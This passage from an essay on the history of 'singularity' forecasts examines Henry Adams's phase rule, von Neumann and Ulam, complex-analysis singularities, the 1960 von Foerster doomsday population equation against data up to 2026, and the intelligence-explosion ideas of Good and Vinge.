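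Maxwell's rock, in the simple version above, doesn't quite meet his definition of instability, because the time it takes to fall grows without limit as the push gets smaller. Boussinesq's equations do meet it. Maxwell thought some principle outside physics, though not outside nature, would have to determine the path.

### Henry Adams and the square root of history

The American historian Henry Adams wanted a law of history that included dates. His essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which he finished on 1 January 1909, treated human thought as a substance that passes through phases, as ice becomes water and water becomes steam. He took the word "phase" from the physicist Willard Gibbs, whose phase rule gives the number of phases of a substance that can exist together at a given temperature and pressure. Adams replaced pressure with attraction, meaning the pull of nature's forces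 on the human mind, and temperature with acceleration.

Gibbs's rule doesn't include time, so Adams couldn't use it to work out how long a phase lasts. He instead used what he called the "electric law of squares", by which the average motion of each phase is the square of the previous phase's. Physics has no such law; the electric force between two charges falls with the square of their distance, which has nothing to do with one period of history following another. Adams was open about his lack of training and described the exercise as guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing".

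Under Adams's rule, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. He dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900. By this rule, the Religious Phase before it had lasted 90,000 years, the square of 300. The Electric Phase after it would last √300, or about 17 years, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase would then last about four years, and thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

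Adams wasn't sure when the Mechanical Phase had ended. He suggested that a physicist might date its end to around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, or might want to wait another hundred years. He worked out only the later case and got about 2025.

| Mechanical Phase | Length in years | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 to 1870 | 270 | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
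| 1600 to 1900 | 300 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1600 to 2000 | 400 | 20 years | 4.5 years | 2024 |

Adams's arithmetic is correct to within a few months. But the table shows that the final date always falls 20 to 25 years after the end of the Mechanical Phase, so the forecast depends almost entirely on a date that he had to choose. If he had chosen 1870, thought would have reached its limit 18 years before he wrote the essay.

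Adams gave 2025 as the result of an alternative assumption, to show that changing the length of the Mechanical Phase hardly affected the length of the last phase. The Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century* gives him too much credit by presenting 2025 as the date of his forecast. It adds that ChatGPT arrived a few years before that date.

The rule also has no singular date, because repeated square roots approach 1 rather than zero. After 17.3 and 4.2 years, the phase lengths continue with 2.04, 1.43, 1.20, 1.09 and 1.05 years. If the rule is extended past 1921, eight phases are over before the end of 1929, and a new one then begins roughly once a year forever. Adams stopped at the fourth phase because he had run out of forms of thought to name, not because the arithmetic required it. Had he halved the length each time, starting with the 300 years from 1600, the phases would have added up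 to 600 years and the series would have had a critical time in 2200.

Adams's dates also depend on measuring time in years, because taking the square root of a phase's length gives a different result in other units. In months, the Mechanical Phase lasts 3,600 months, the next phase 60 and the one after that 7.7, so the end comes in 1905. In centuries, the lengths are 3, 1.73 and 1.32, which puts the end in 2205. Whatever the unit, the phase lengths approach one unit. Halving doesn't depend on the unit, because half of 300 years is the same length of time in months or centuries.

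Adams also assigned each phase a "value", such as 6, 36 or 1,296. The next in the series is about 1.7 million, which he treated as equivalent to a straight line to infinity. But once the phases last about a year each, his rule squares the quantity every year, which corresponds to dx/dt = 0.69 x ln x. The quantity then grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Adams estimated that the power available to society had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, a thousandfold increase. Steady growth of about 7% a year would produce the same increase, so his estimate is not evidence that growth was faster than exponential.

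Before he settled on electricity, Adams tried another analogy, the closest in the essay to a mathematical singularity. The comet of 1843 fell towards the Sun for centuries in what looked like a straight line. Adams gave its acceleration as kM/r², where k is the constant of gravitation, M the mass of the Sun and r the comet's distance from the Sun's centre. A body that fell straight towards a point with that acceleration would reach it in a finite time, at infinite speed. The comet instead swung round the Sun in a few hours, at about 350 miles a second, and flew back the way it had come.

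The formula leaves out the comet's slight sideways motion, which acts like an outward push proportional to 1/r³. When the comet was as far from the Sun as the Earth is, this push was about 1% of the Sun's pull, but it grows faster than the pull as r shrinks. It equalled the pull at about twice the comet's closest distance to the Sun, then exceeded it and turned the comet round, so including the push in the formula removes the singularity.

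Adams noticed that if thought followed the comet's path, it had already passed its closest point and would start to slow down, although no one would be able to tell for another fifty years. He gave up the analogy because he thought society had accelerated far more than any comet.

He was more cautious about what would follow the last phase. It might be an indefinitely long stationary period, like the one the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen. If people instead came to control forces on a cosmic scale, the results might be as surprising as the change of a worm into a butterfly. He asked his readers to imagine an ape a hundred thousand years ago wondering what it could become next. It would have wanted to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, but felt "no conscious wish to become a mathematician".

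### One conversation with von Neumann

The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote a long obituary for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it he mentions a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. These, he writes, seem to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on. This has become the standard early citation for the technological singularity, decades before Vernor Vinge popularized the term.

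People usually attribute the words to von Neumann. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points out that a *Forbes* article attributed them to von Neumann in 1958, when he was already dead. Ulam put the preceding remark in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not this one. He also did not say when the conversation took place or who else took part.

An earlier version of the obituary survives in the archive of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had worked. On 30 December 1957, Ulam sent it to the Institute's director, Robert Oppenheimer, calling it a tentative first draft, written in haste. Oppenheimer replied ten days later that he would not change a word (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

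The sentence about the singularity is the same in the draft as in print, so the phrase didn't come from an editor. This doesn't show whether Ulam was remembering von Neumann's expression or supplying his own. Ulam changed a few words in the surrounding text and added material such as a story about von Neumann's knowledge of Civil War battlefields, but he left the sentence unchanged.

Elsewhere on the page, Ulam says that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", which suggests the phrase is his. But shortly afterwards Ulam, speaking for himself, uses another term from the same branch of mathematics to describe how von Neumann thought about the future, so the phrase could also be Ulam's. It seems safest to credit von Neumann with the subject of the conversation and leave open who chose the wording.

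### What makes a singularity essential

Ulam was writing for mathematicians, who would have recognised "essential" as a technical term, though a general reader might take it for filler. Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014), a post by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, makes this point and takes the phrase to refer to a breakdown of predictability.

The term belongs to complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Complex numbers have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and one can picture them as points on a plane. The function 1/z becomes infinite at z = 0, and at every point 0.01 from zero its size is 100. Mathematicians call such a point a pole. It is a fairly mild kind of singularity, because multiplying the function by z removes it.

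The size of e^(1/z), where e is about 2.718, depends on the direction from which z approaches zero. At z = 0.1 the function is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At z = −0.1 it is about 0.00005, and at z = 0.1i its size is exactly 1. At a distance of 0.01 from zero, the sizes in the same three directions are about 2.7 × 10⁴³, 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and exactly 1. The function remains unbounded near zero even when multiplied by any power of z, so its singularity there is called essential.

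In the nineteenth century Felice Casorati and Karl Weierstrass proved that in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Émile Picard then proved that it takes every value, with at most one exception, infinitely often. For example, e^(1/z) equals 5 whenever 1/z = 1.609 + 6.283ki, for any whole number k. With k = 1 the point lies 0.154 from zero, and with k = 100 it lies 0.0016 from zero. Infinitely many such points close in on the singularity, and the same is true for every other value except zero, which the function never takes.

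An essential singularity, such as that of e^(1/z) at zero, is a better picture of an unpredictable future than a function that simply goes to infinity. If z is within 0.001 of zero, 1/z must be more than 1,000 in size, but e^(1/z) could have almost any value. A tiny change of position can make an enormous difference, as at Maxwell's singular points, but there are far more than two possible outcomes.

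The comparison is limited because history approaches a date along a line, not from every direction on a plane. Along a line, some functions look calm near an essential singularity, while others vary wildly. The function sin(1/t), for example, swings between −1 and 1 infinitely often as t approaches zero.

Backreaction uses the function e^(−1/x), which goes to zero along with all its rates of change as x approaches zero from the right, but becomes infinite as x approaches zero from the left. To build a well-behaved history from the right-hand half, let a quantity be exactly zero up to t = 0 and equal to e^(−1/t) afterwards. It reaches 0.00005 at t = 0.1, 0.14 at t = 0.5 and 0.37 at t = 1. An observer with perfect records up to t = 0 would find that the quantity and all its rates of change were zero, and would forecast that it would stay at zero forever.

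### Forecasting by continuation

The other mathematical term in the obituary comes about a page later. Ulam writes that von Neumann's encyclopedic knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". (In the draft he had written "analytic prolongation", which is closer to the French term.)

Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known. For many functions that scientists use, the values on any short stretch determine the function everywhere that continuation can reach. From the value and the rates of change at a single point, one can write the function as an infinite sum of powers. For x = 1/(1 − t), the solution of the short model, the sum is 1 + t + t² + t³ + .... At t = 0.5 the first ten terms give 1.998, close to the true value of 2. At t = 0.9 they give only 6.5 instead of 10, but more terms bring the sum closer. At t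 = 1.5 more terms make the approximation worse, since ten terms give 113 and twenty give about 6,600.

The sum works only as far as the nearest singularity, which here is at t = 1. A mathematician can get past it by starting a new sum at a point off to one side, in the complex plane, and working round the singularity in steps. For 1/(1 − t), this gives a population of −1 at t = 2. For a quantity that blows up like 1/√(1 − t), the answer at t = 2 is i or −i, depending on which side the path takes. A historian can't take either path, because historical records exist only along the line of time, where continuation stops at the singularity.

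Continuation by a single sum can also fail at a date when nothing happens. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, measured from its midpoint, is x = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). It has no singularity at any real time, but it has two on the complex plane at a distance of π, or about 3.14, from the midpoint. A sum that starts at the midpoint therefore breaks down beyond t = 3.14, where the curve is smoothly passing 96% of its ceiling. If a forecaster's extrapolation goes wild at some date, that shows a limit of the method, but it may not mean that anything happens then.

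Ulam thought von Neumann's method had produced mostly "amazingly correct" forecasts of the politics that led to the Second World War and of military events during it. After the war, von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity was extremely likely, and he was wrong. Ulam's explanation was that von Neumann, a founder of game theory, took too exclusively rational a view of the causes of events.

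### The size of the Earth as a neglected term

Von Neumann (1955) wrote about accelerating technology in his own name in *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955. He argued that the industrial revolution had run into a limit that nobody had needed to think about before. He was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and he knew singularities from his work on shock waves and the artificial viscosity he used to compute them. The word "singularity" doesn't appear in the essay, but the argument has the form of a crossover.

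Von Neumann wrote that people had mostly used faster transport and communication to do things over a larger area in the same time, rather than to do the same things in less time. Human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. States, markets and armies grew, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created, but it could continue only while there was room.

A rough calculation shows how suddenly the available space runs out. Suppose that an organisation can manage whatever its people can reach in ten hours. On a flat surface, they can reach an area of πr², where r is the distance travelled. A train at 60 kilometres an hour covers 600 kilometres, which gives 0.22% of the Earth's surface. Correcting for the Earth's curvature changes that area by less than a thousandth. A jet at 900 kilometres an hour covers 9,000 kilometres, for which the flat formula gives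 50% of the Earth's surface and the true figure is 42%. At 2,000 kilometres an hour, the formula gives about two and a half times the area of the planet.

From then on, more speed can't extend the area any further and starts to shorten the time available. Von Neumann saw this first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small as military units, and by 1955 a new nuclear technique might decide a war before anyone could devise a defence. He wrote that the effects of technology were now "of the same order of magnitude" as the globe itself, a phrase applied mathematicians use for a term too large to ignore.

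He gave climate as another example. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that another fifteen degrees would probably melt the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. He expected people to control the climate deliberately within a few decades, perhaps by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on ice. Because any such measure would affect every country, he thought it would bind nations' affairs together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had.

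In this account, the break comes from the fixed size of the Earth, a limit that any kind of growth would eventually have reached. Nothing becomes infinite. In a talk on atomic warfare from about the same time, von Neumann estimated that the total capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945. That is a thousandfold increase in ten years, where Adams had counted a thousandfold increase of power in a hundred years, but the growth is still exponential.

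Von Neumann also disagreed with Maxwell about what could be predicted. He believed that science would soon be able to predict the effects of interfering with the atmosphere, which Lorenz's work later made look optimistic. But he thought nobody could predict how technology would transform politics and society, and he wrote that most first guesses about this turn out to be wrong. He expected the crisis to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980 and said that nobody could tell when it would end or what would replace it.

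Von Neumann rejected a ban on dangerous technologies because useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate, and because only a world authority could enforce a ban. He offered no general cure, only a long series of small, correct decisions. Some of his own predictions bear out his warning that most first guesses about the effects of technological change are wrong. He thought that within a few decades energy might be free, like the air, with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemicals.

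## The 1960 equation that dated a population singularity to November 2026

Henry Adams could move his final date by choosing when one of his phases ended, but three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated theirs from data. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a growth equation to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. According to the equation, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if growth continued in the same way. That date has passed, so readers can compare the equation with actual population growth.

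Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), by a historian who has read his papers, reports that he had also trained as a magician.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

In the logistic model, crowding lowers growth per head as numbers rise. Von Foerster and his co-authors accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles. They thought people might be different, because people communicate and so can form coalitions. If the coalitions become strong enough, the population stops behaving like many competing players and behaves like a single player in a game against nature. Extra people then help overcome hazards, and growth per head rises with numbers.

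The authors wrote a for growth per head, which is births minus deaths per person per year, and N for the population. They assumed that a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to find from data. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is hyperbolic growth, and its solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k

where K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. If k is exactly 1, the equation is the short model dx/dt = x² in different units.

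The solution also gives the doubling time. Suppose τ years are left until t*. For N to double, τ^k has to halve, so the time left has to shrink to τ/2^(1/k). With the paper's value of k, 0.99, that is 0.497τ. Doubling therefore takes 0.503τ, or about half the time left, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The general formula in the paper gives the same answer, but the coefficient is printed there as 0.445, which doesn't follow from the formula. For 1960, when 67 years were left, the correct coefficient gives a doubling time of 34 years, and the printed one gives 30.

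### The fit

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population for dates between the year 0 and 1958, from sources such as encyclopedias, almanacs and the United Nations. They threw out figures that seemed to be copied from one another. They then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, and obtained:

- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
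- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root-mean-square difference between the estimates and the curve was about 7%. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" had called growth per head a "weak function" of population, but a k of 0.99 makes it almost exactly proportional to population.

A hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so 2026.87 isn't precise enough to identify Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact date was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, 13 November. Cohen also pointed to the error of plus or minus five and a half years, which gives a range from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

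The prediction fails even allowing for its wide error bar. With t* moved to the end of that range and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives 33 billion people for November 2026. Getting the actual 8.3 billion requires moving t* to about 2049, a shift of four times the stated error. The error bar reflects only how precisely the data fix the date if the equation is right, so it doesn't account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

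The authors wrote confidently about the extrapolation. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the equation and the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they needed to extend the data by only 4% of the time since the year 0. But on their curve, population had doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many more times by 2026.

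The 7% should also be read with caution, because some of the figures that the curve closely matched were probably poor. For the year 0, the formula gives about 95 million people, while most modern estimates are two to three times as high.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot also playfully ran the equation backwards. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of when the universe began. They explained that communication between people would lose its meaning that far back, so they did recognise a limit to the equation's range in one direction.

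### The population from 1960 to 2026

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates. The fourth column gives the formula's growth rate, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until November 2026.

| Date | Years left | Formula, billions | Formula's growth rate per year | Estimate, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.8 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 51.9 | 3.6 | 1.9% | 4.1 |
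| 1990 | 36.9 | 5.0 | 2.7% | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 3.7% | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 26.6 | 14% | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 8.3 |

The last estimate comes from the United Nations data portal, as reported in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

For about thirty years the formula's predictions were too low. Later accounts give different dates for when it failed. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) describes it as on track through 1973. MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, puts the break around 2000. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

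Growth rates help reconcile these dates. The population passed 4 billion in 1974, according to *News just in*, a post by the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026). That implies average growth of 2.1% a year since 1960, compared with 1.7% under the formula. Between 1974 and 1987, when the population reached 5 billion, growth averaged 1.7%, compared with 2.2% under the formula. So the real growth rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, but the population was about 13% above the formula's figure by then and didn't fall below it until around 1994. By 2000 the population was about 11% below the formula's figure, and by 2020 it was 70% below.

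The global population growth rate had peaked even earlier, at a little over 2% a year. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the peak in the 1960s, just after the paper came out. A forecaster who watched only the total population would have seen the prediction doing better than expected for years after the growth rate began to fall.

Hart summarizes the change by comparing two doublings. World population took 48 years to grow from 2 billion to 4 billion, from 1926 to 1974, and another 48 to reach 8 billion in 2022. Under the formula, the second doubling takes only 23 years. Exponential growth would produce equal doubling times, though the actual growth rate rose and then fell between 1926 and 2022.

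### What the equation left out

The equation omitted, among other things, the biological limit on births. If every woman and girl on Earth had a baby every year and nobody ever died, the population would grow by about 50% a year. The formula's growth rate passed that in late 2024. A more realistic limit is about 4% a year, roughly the most that any country has sustained from births alone, and the formula passed that in 2002. The equation therefore had to fail before its critical time.

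One day before the singularity, the formula gives a population of 62 trillion, which still leaves each person 2.2 square metres of land. The paper's prediction that people would be "squeezed to death" therefore applies only to the last few hours.

A cap on the growth rate, like the one in the earlier rule x²/(1 + 0.001x), removes the infinity but doesn't stop growth. If the equation had neglected only the biological limit, the population would have kept growing at several per cent a year until something else intervened. The growth rate instead peaked at about half of the realistic biological ceiling and then fell, so that limit didn't cause the fall.

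Growth slowed because people had fewer children. According to Hart, women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and births have fallen from 32 to 16 a year per thousand people. In *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, Turner (2025) writes that prosperous societies with well-educated women have consistently had low fertility over the past half-century. Income can't be the whole explanation, because recent declines have been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) attributes these declines to modern life more generally, which makes it easy to have no children and harder to have a third.

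This contradicts one step in the 1960 argument. Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that growth per head "reflects in a sense the living standard" of a population. They assumed that better cooperation improves living conditions, and that populations grow faster when people live better. For most of history, better living conditions mainly meant that fewer children died, so the assumption held. Once people grew rich enough, and enough women had schooling and contraception, better living conditions went with fewer births. Cooperation continued to produce technology, probably faster than before, but no longer increased the population at the same rate.

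For the world as a whole, this term was small in 1960, as a neglected term should be. Birth rates in France had been falling since around 1800, and demographers already had a standard account of how countries move from high birth and death rates to low ones. But in most of the world death rates had fallen first and birth rates hadn't followed, so the global total showed little sign of a slowdown. The slowdown then came in the last 3% of the time between the year 0 and t*, much as the crowding term in the earlier worked example became dominant only near the end.

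John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, was among those who foresaw the slowdown in population growth. In "The Numbers Game", a chapter of his 1972 book *The Doomsday Syndrome*, he wrote that there were already signs that social forces would hold back the fastest-growing populations within a few decades. At the time, the world's population was well ahead of the doomsday curve.

### Putting a limit back in

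*Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, a follow-up to the same blog post, repairs the equation with the kind of factor that turns exponential growth into a logistic curve:

dN/dt = αN^(1 + 1/k) × [1 − (N/M)^μ]

Here α is a constant like a₀, M is the largest population the Earth can hold, and μ sets how abruptly the limit takes effect. As N approaches M, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops, so the singularity disappears. According to the post, several choices of the constants fit the data reasonably well.

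The simplest choice is to set both k and μ to 1. The equation then has the same form as the full model x² − 0.001x³ and can be solved by hand. The next table is based on two curves with possible ceilings of 10.3 billion, the peak that Hart cites from current projections, and 9 billion. Both curves must pass through 3 billion people in 1960 and 8 billion in 2022.

| Curve | 2 billion | 4 billion | 5 billion | 6 billion |
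|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual population | 1926 | 1974 | 1987 | 1999 |
| Ceiling of 9 billion | 1932 | 1976 | 1988 | 1999 |
| Ceiling of 10.3 billion | 1927 | 1979 | 1992 | 2003 |

Both ceilings fit the population data tolerably, and either is far better than the infinite population the 1960 equation predicts. The lower one fits better after 1960 and gives about 8.8 billion people in 2050, while the higher one fits better before 1960 and gives about 9.8 billion. The ceiling still can't be determined from the data, even though growth is well past its peak.

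The corrected equation also makes the percentage growth rate peak too late, an error that doesn't show in the population totals. With these constants, the rate is highest when the population is at half its ceiling, which would be 4.5 or 5.2 billion people. The real rate peaked in the 1960s, at around 3.3 billion. A smaller μ makes the rate peak at a smaller population, but not below about 37% of the ceiling, which is 3.8 billion people for a ceiling of 10.3 billion. Growth began to slow earlier than a limit based only on crowding would suggest.

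That fits with the history of fertility. Hart notes that food production has more than kept pace with population, and people in rich countries with plenty of food were among the first to have small families. This is evidence against the shortage of food and land that the letter M suggests, although *End of the world in 2026?* does criticize the original model for ignoring finite resources. Population rose over the same decades as incomes and schooling, so a term in N can stand in for them in a fit. But that term would be a bad guide if the population fell while people stayed rich and educated, because the equation implies that growth would then pick up again.

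One can also keep the singularity and move its date. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with t* near 2100 and k = 1.17 looks reasonable too. But that curve requires population growth of about 1.6% a year in 2026, and rising, while the actual rate is about half that and falling. Someone who ignored the growth rate could probably keep moving the date back in this way for some time.

### Sixty-six years of argument

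Newspapers around the world discussed the paper, and Walt Kelly included it in his comic strip *Pogo*. *Science* printed two batches of letters about it in 1961, and the authors answered them. In April 1962 they published a further reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Umpleby lists this reply and the rest of the exchange in *Papers on World Population*.

That title draws a fair distinction. A projection describes what would happen if a pattern continued, while a forecast is a claim that it will continue. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, since it says that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over two millennia. But the paper also says that its authors "can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is the language of a forecast.

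The disagreement was partly between professions. Demographers built their projections from births and deaths at each age and tended to expect growth to stabilize. The natural scientists who defended the equation looked at total population, and thought the demographers were overlooking people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. For a long time, the scientists were closer on the total. When the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* in July 1975 whether doomsday was on target, the world had about 4.1 billion people and the formula gave 3.6 billion. Writing at about the time the population passed 4 billion, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977) calculated in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that it would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at the growth rate at the time, and mentioned others who thought it had already hit its ceiling.

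In September 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby returned to the question in *Science* with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". That April the Los Angeles Times, in *The Nation* (1987), had put the population at about 5 billion, compared with the formula's 4.7 billion. But the lead had shrunk from about 13% in 1975 to about 7%. The population was therefore growing more slowly than the equation predicted, and the equation's singularity requires growth to keep accelerating.

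*Science* returned to the paper in October 2026 with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha (2026), who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the retrospective treats the paper's modelling fairly and covers both its successes and its failure, but misses the joke. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolating from past data is hopeless for a system that adapts and regulates itself, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

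Rocha is surely right that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population. Time magazine said so in its 1960 report on the paper. It is harder to say how much of the rest was a joke. The paper concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations, which is itself an extrapolation from the past. Von Foerster defended the work in print without ever saying that any of it was a joke. MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers that he once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter, learned just before publication that the letter was a joke, and had to rewrite his reply quickly. Von Foerster then mostly left the subject alone, apart from a 1966 laboratory report, "The Numbers of Man, Past and Future".

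Most likely, the date was a joke, the fit was serious, and the infinity was meant to show that the growth couldn't go on. If so, the paper's main conclusion was correct. The paper still got the mechanism wrong, and the intent behind the equation doesn't affect how it performed after 1990.

Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, in which growth per head can only rise with population, but the paper's last page is about how to get people to have fewer children.

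### A thermostat for people

Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep the population constant. They saw no need to wait for famine or disease, since society now shaped people's surroundings more than nature did. People were also living longer and nobody wanted to reverse that, so the mechanism would have to act on births. For a constant population, births per person per year have to equal one divided by the average lifespan. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

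That is close to what happened. The birth rate has halved, and women now have 2.2 children on average. For a lifespan of 73 years, the paper's rule calls for about 14 births a year per thousand people, and the current figure is 16. Yet nobody built a global control mechanism, and the paper had warned that the job would be "extraordinarily difficult" and get harder with time.

Von Foerster and his co-authors were vague about how the control would work, but they listed other people's proposals, including legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. *Time* reported that von Foerster, who had three children, considered such taxes comparatively painless. MacEachern asks whether the authors had birth control or coercion in mind, which is unclear from the paper. Some governments later used coercion. China limited most families to one or two children for decades, and India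 carried out mass sterilisations in the 1970s. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968, wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments for a coercive campaign in India. Such programmes lowered births in some places, but fertility also fell steeply in many countries without coercion.

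Within weeks of publication, a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*, sent von Foerster a better proposal. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". She had two teenage daughters and a part-time job, and was pregnant again in middle age, though she had not wanted to be. Her letter, which MacEachern found in the archive, describes a cause of high birth rates that the equation leaves out, unwanted pregnancy. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she wrote.

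Individual choice has cut births about as much as the authors asked, but it doesn't work like a thermostat, which corrects deviations from a target in either direction. The authors wanted the population kept constant and treated the particular level as secondary, but parents deciding whether to have another child have no reason to aim for a constant population or a particular level. The population can also keep growing for decades after fertility falls to the level at which each generation just replaces itself, because the large generations already born have yet to have their own children. An engineer would expect a control system with such a long delay to overshoot.

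IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that finds global fertility is probably below replacement as of 2026, for the first time on record. Hart cites projections that the population will peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century and then probably fall. In *The Future Has No Data*, Gilman (2026) points out that any projection more than a few decades ahead, including these, must assume how many children women not yet born will decide to have.

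## Vernor Vinge's singularity as a limit on prediction, 1965 to 1998

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that forecasters would soon have to predict the choices of minds better than their own, which would be harder than predicting the choices of people not yet born. From 1982 he called the point at which this would happen a singularity. His account of how such minds would arise follows an older argument by the British statistician I. J. Good.

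### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. He gave talks on intelligent machines in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and turned them into *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely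 than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good didn't call this a singularity, and nothing in his argument has to become infinite. Nothing becomes infinite in a nuclear explosion either, since the chain reaction grows exponentially for only about a microsecond before the bomb blows itself apart.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. If every machine can design a better one, the machines keep improving, but they may not get far. Suppose the easy improvements come first, so that the first machine's successor is 10% better, the next is 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. No machine in the series would be more than about 21% better than the first. A machine that surpasses any one person also may not surpass the thousands of people who now design machines together, although running many copies of it would narrow the gap.

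### A story nobody could write

Vinge published his first story in 1965 and taught at San Diego State University until 2000, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee that becomes highly intelligent through a link to a computer. Classics of Science Fiction's *If we cant imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025) recounts that Vinge proposed a sequel about a superhumanly intelligent person and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it. In the version on the web page *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, Campbell told him, "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!"

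In 1982 Vinge met the same difficulty in forecasting. He said on a panel that if people ever built a machine as intelligent as a human, things would very soon be different. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he later recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on that panel.

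Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first published piece on the subject. In about 900 words, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then pass through a change as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this already troubled some science fiction writers, who work by extrapolating, because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. In his view, an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. Mathematicians already used the word "singularity" for a point that extrapolation can't get past.

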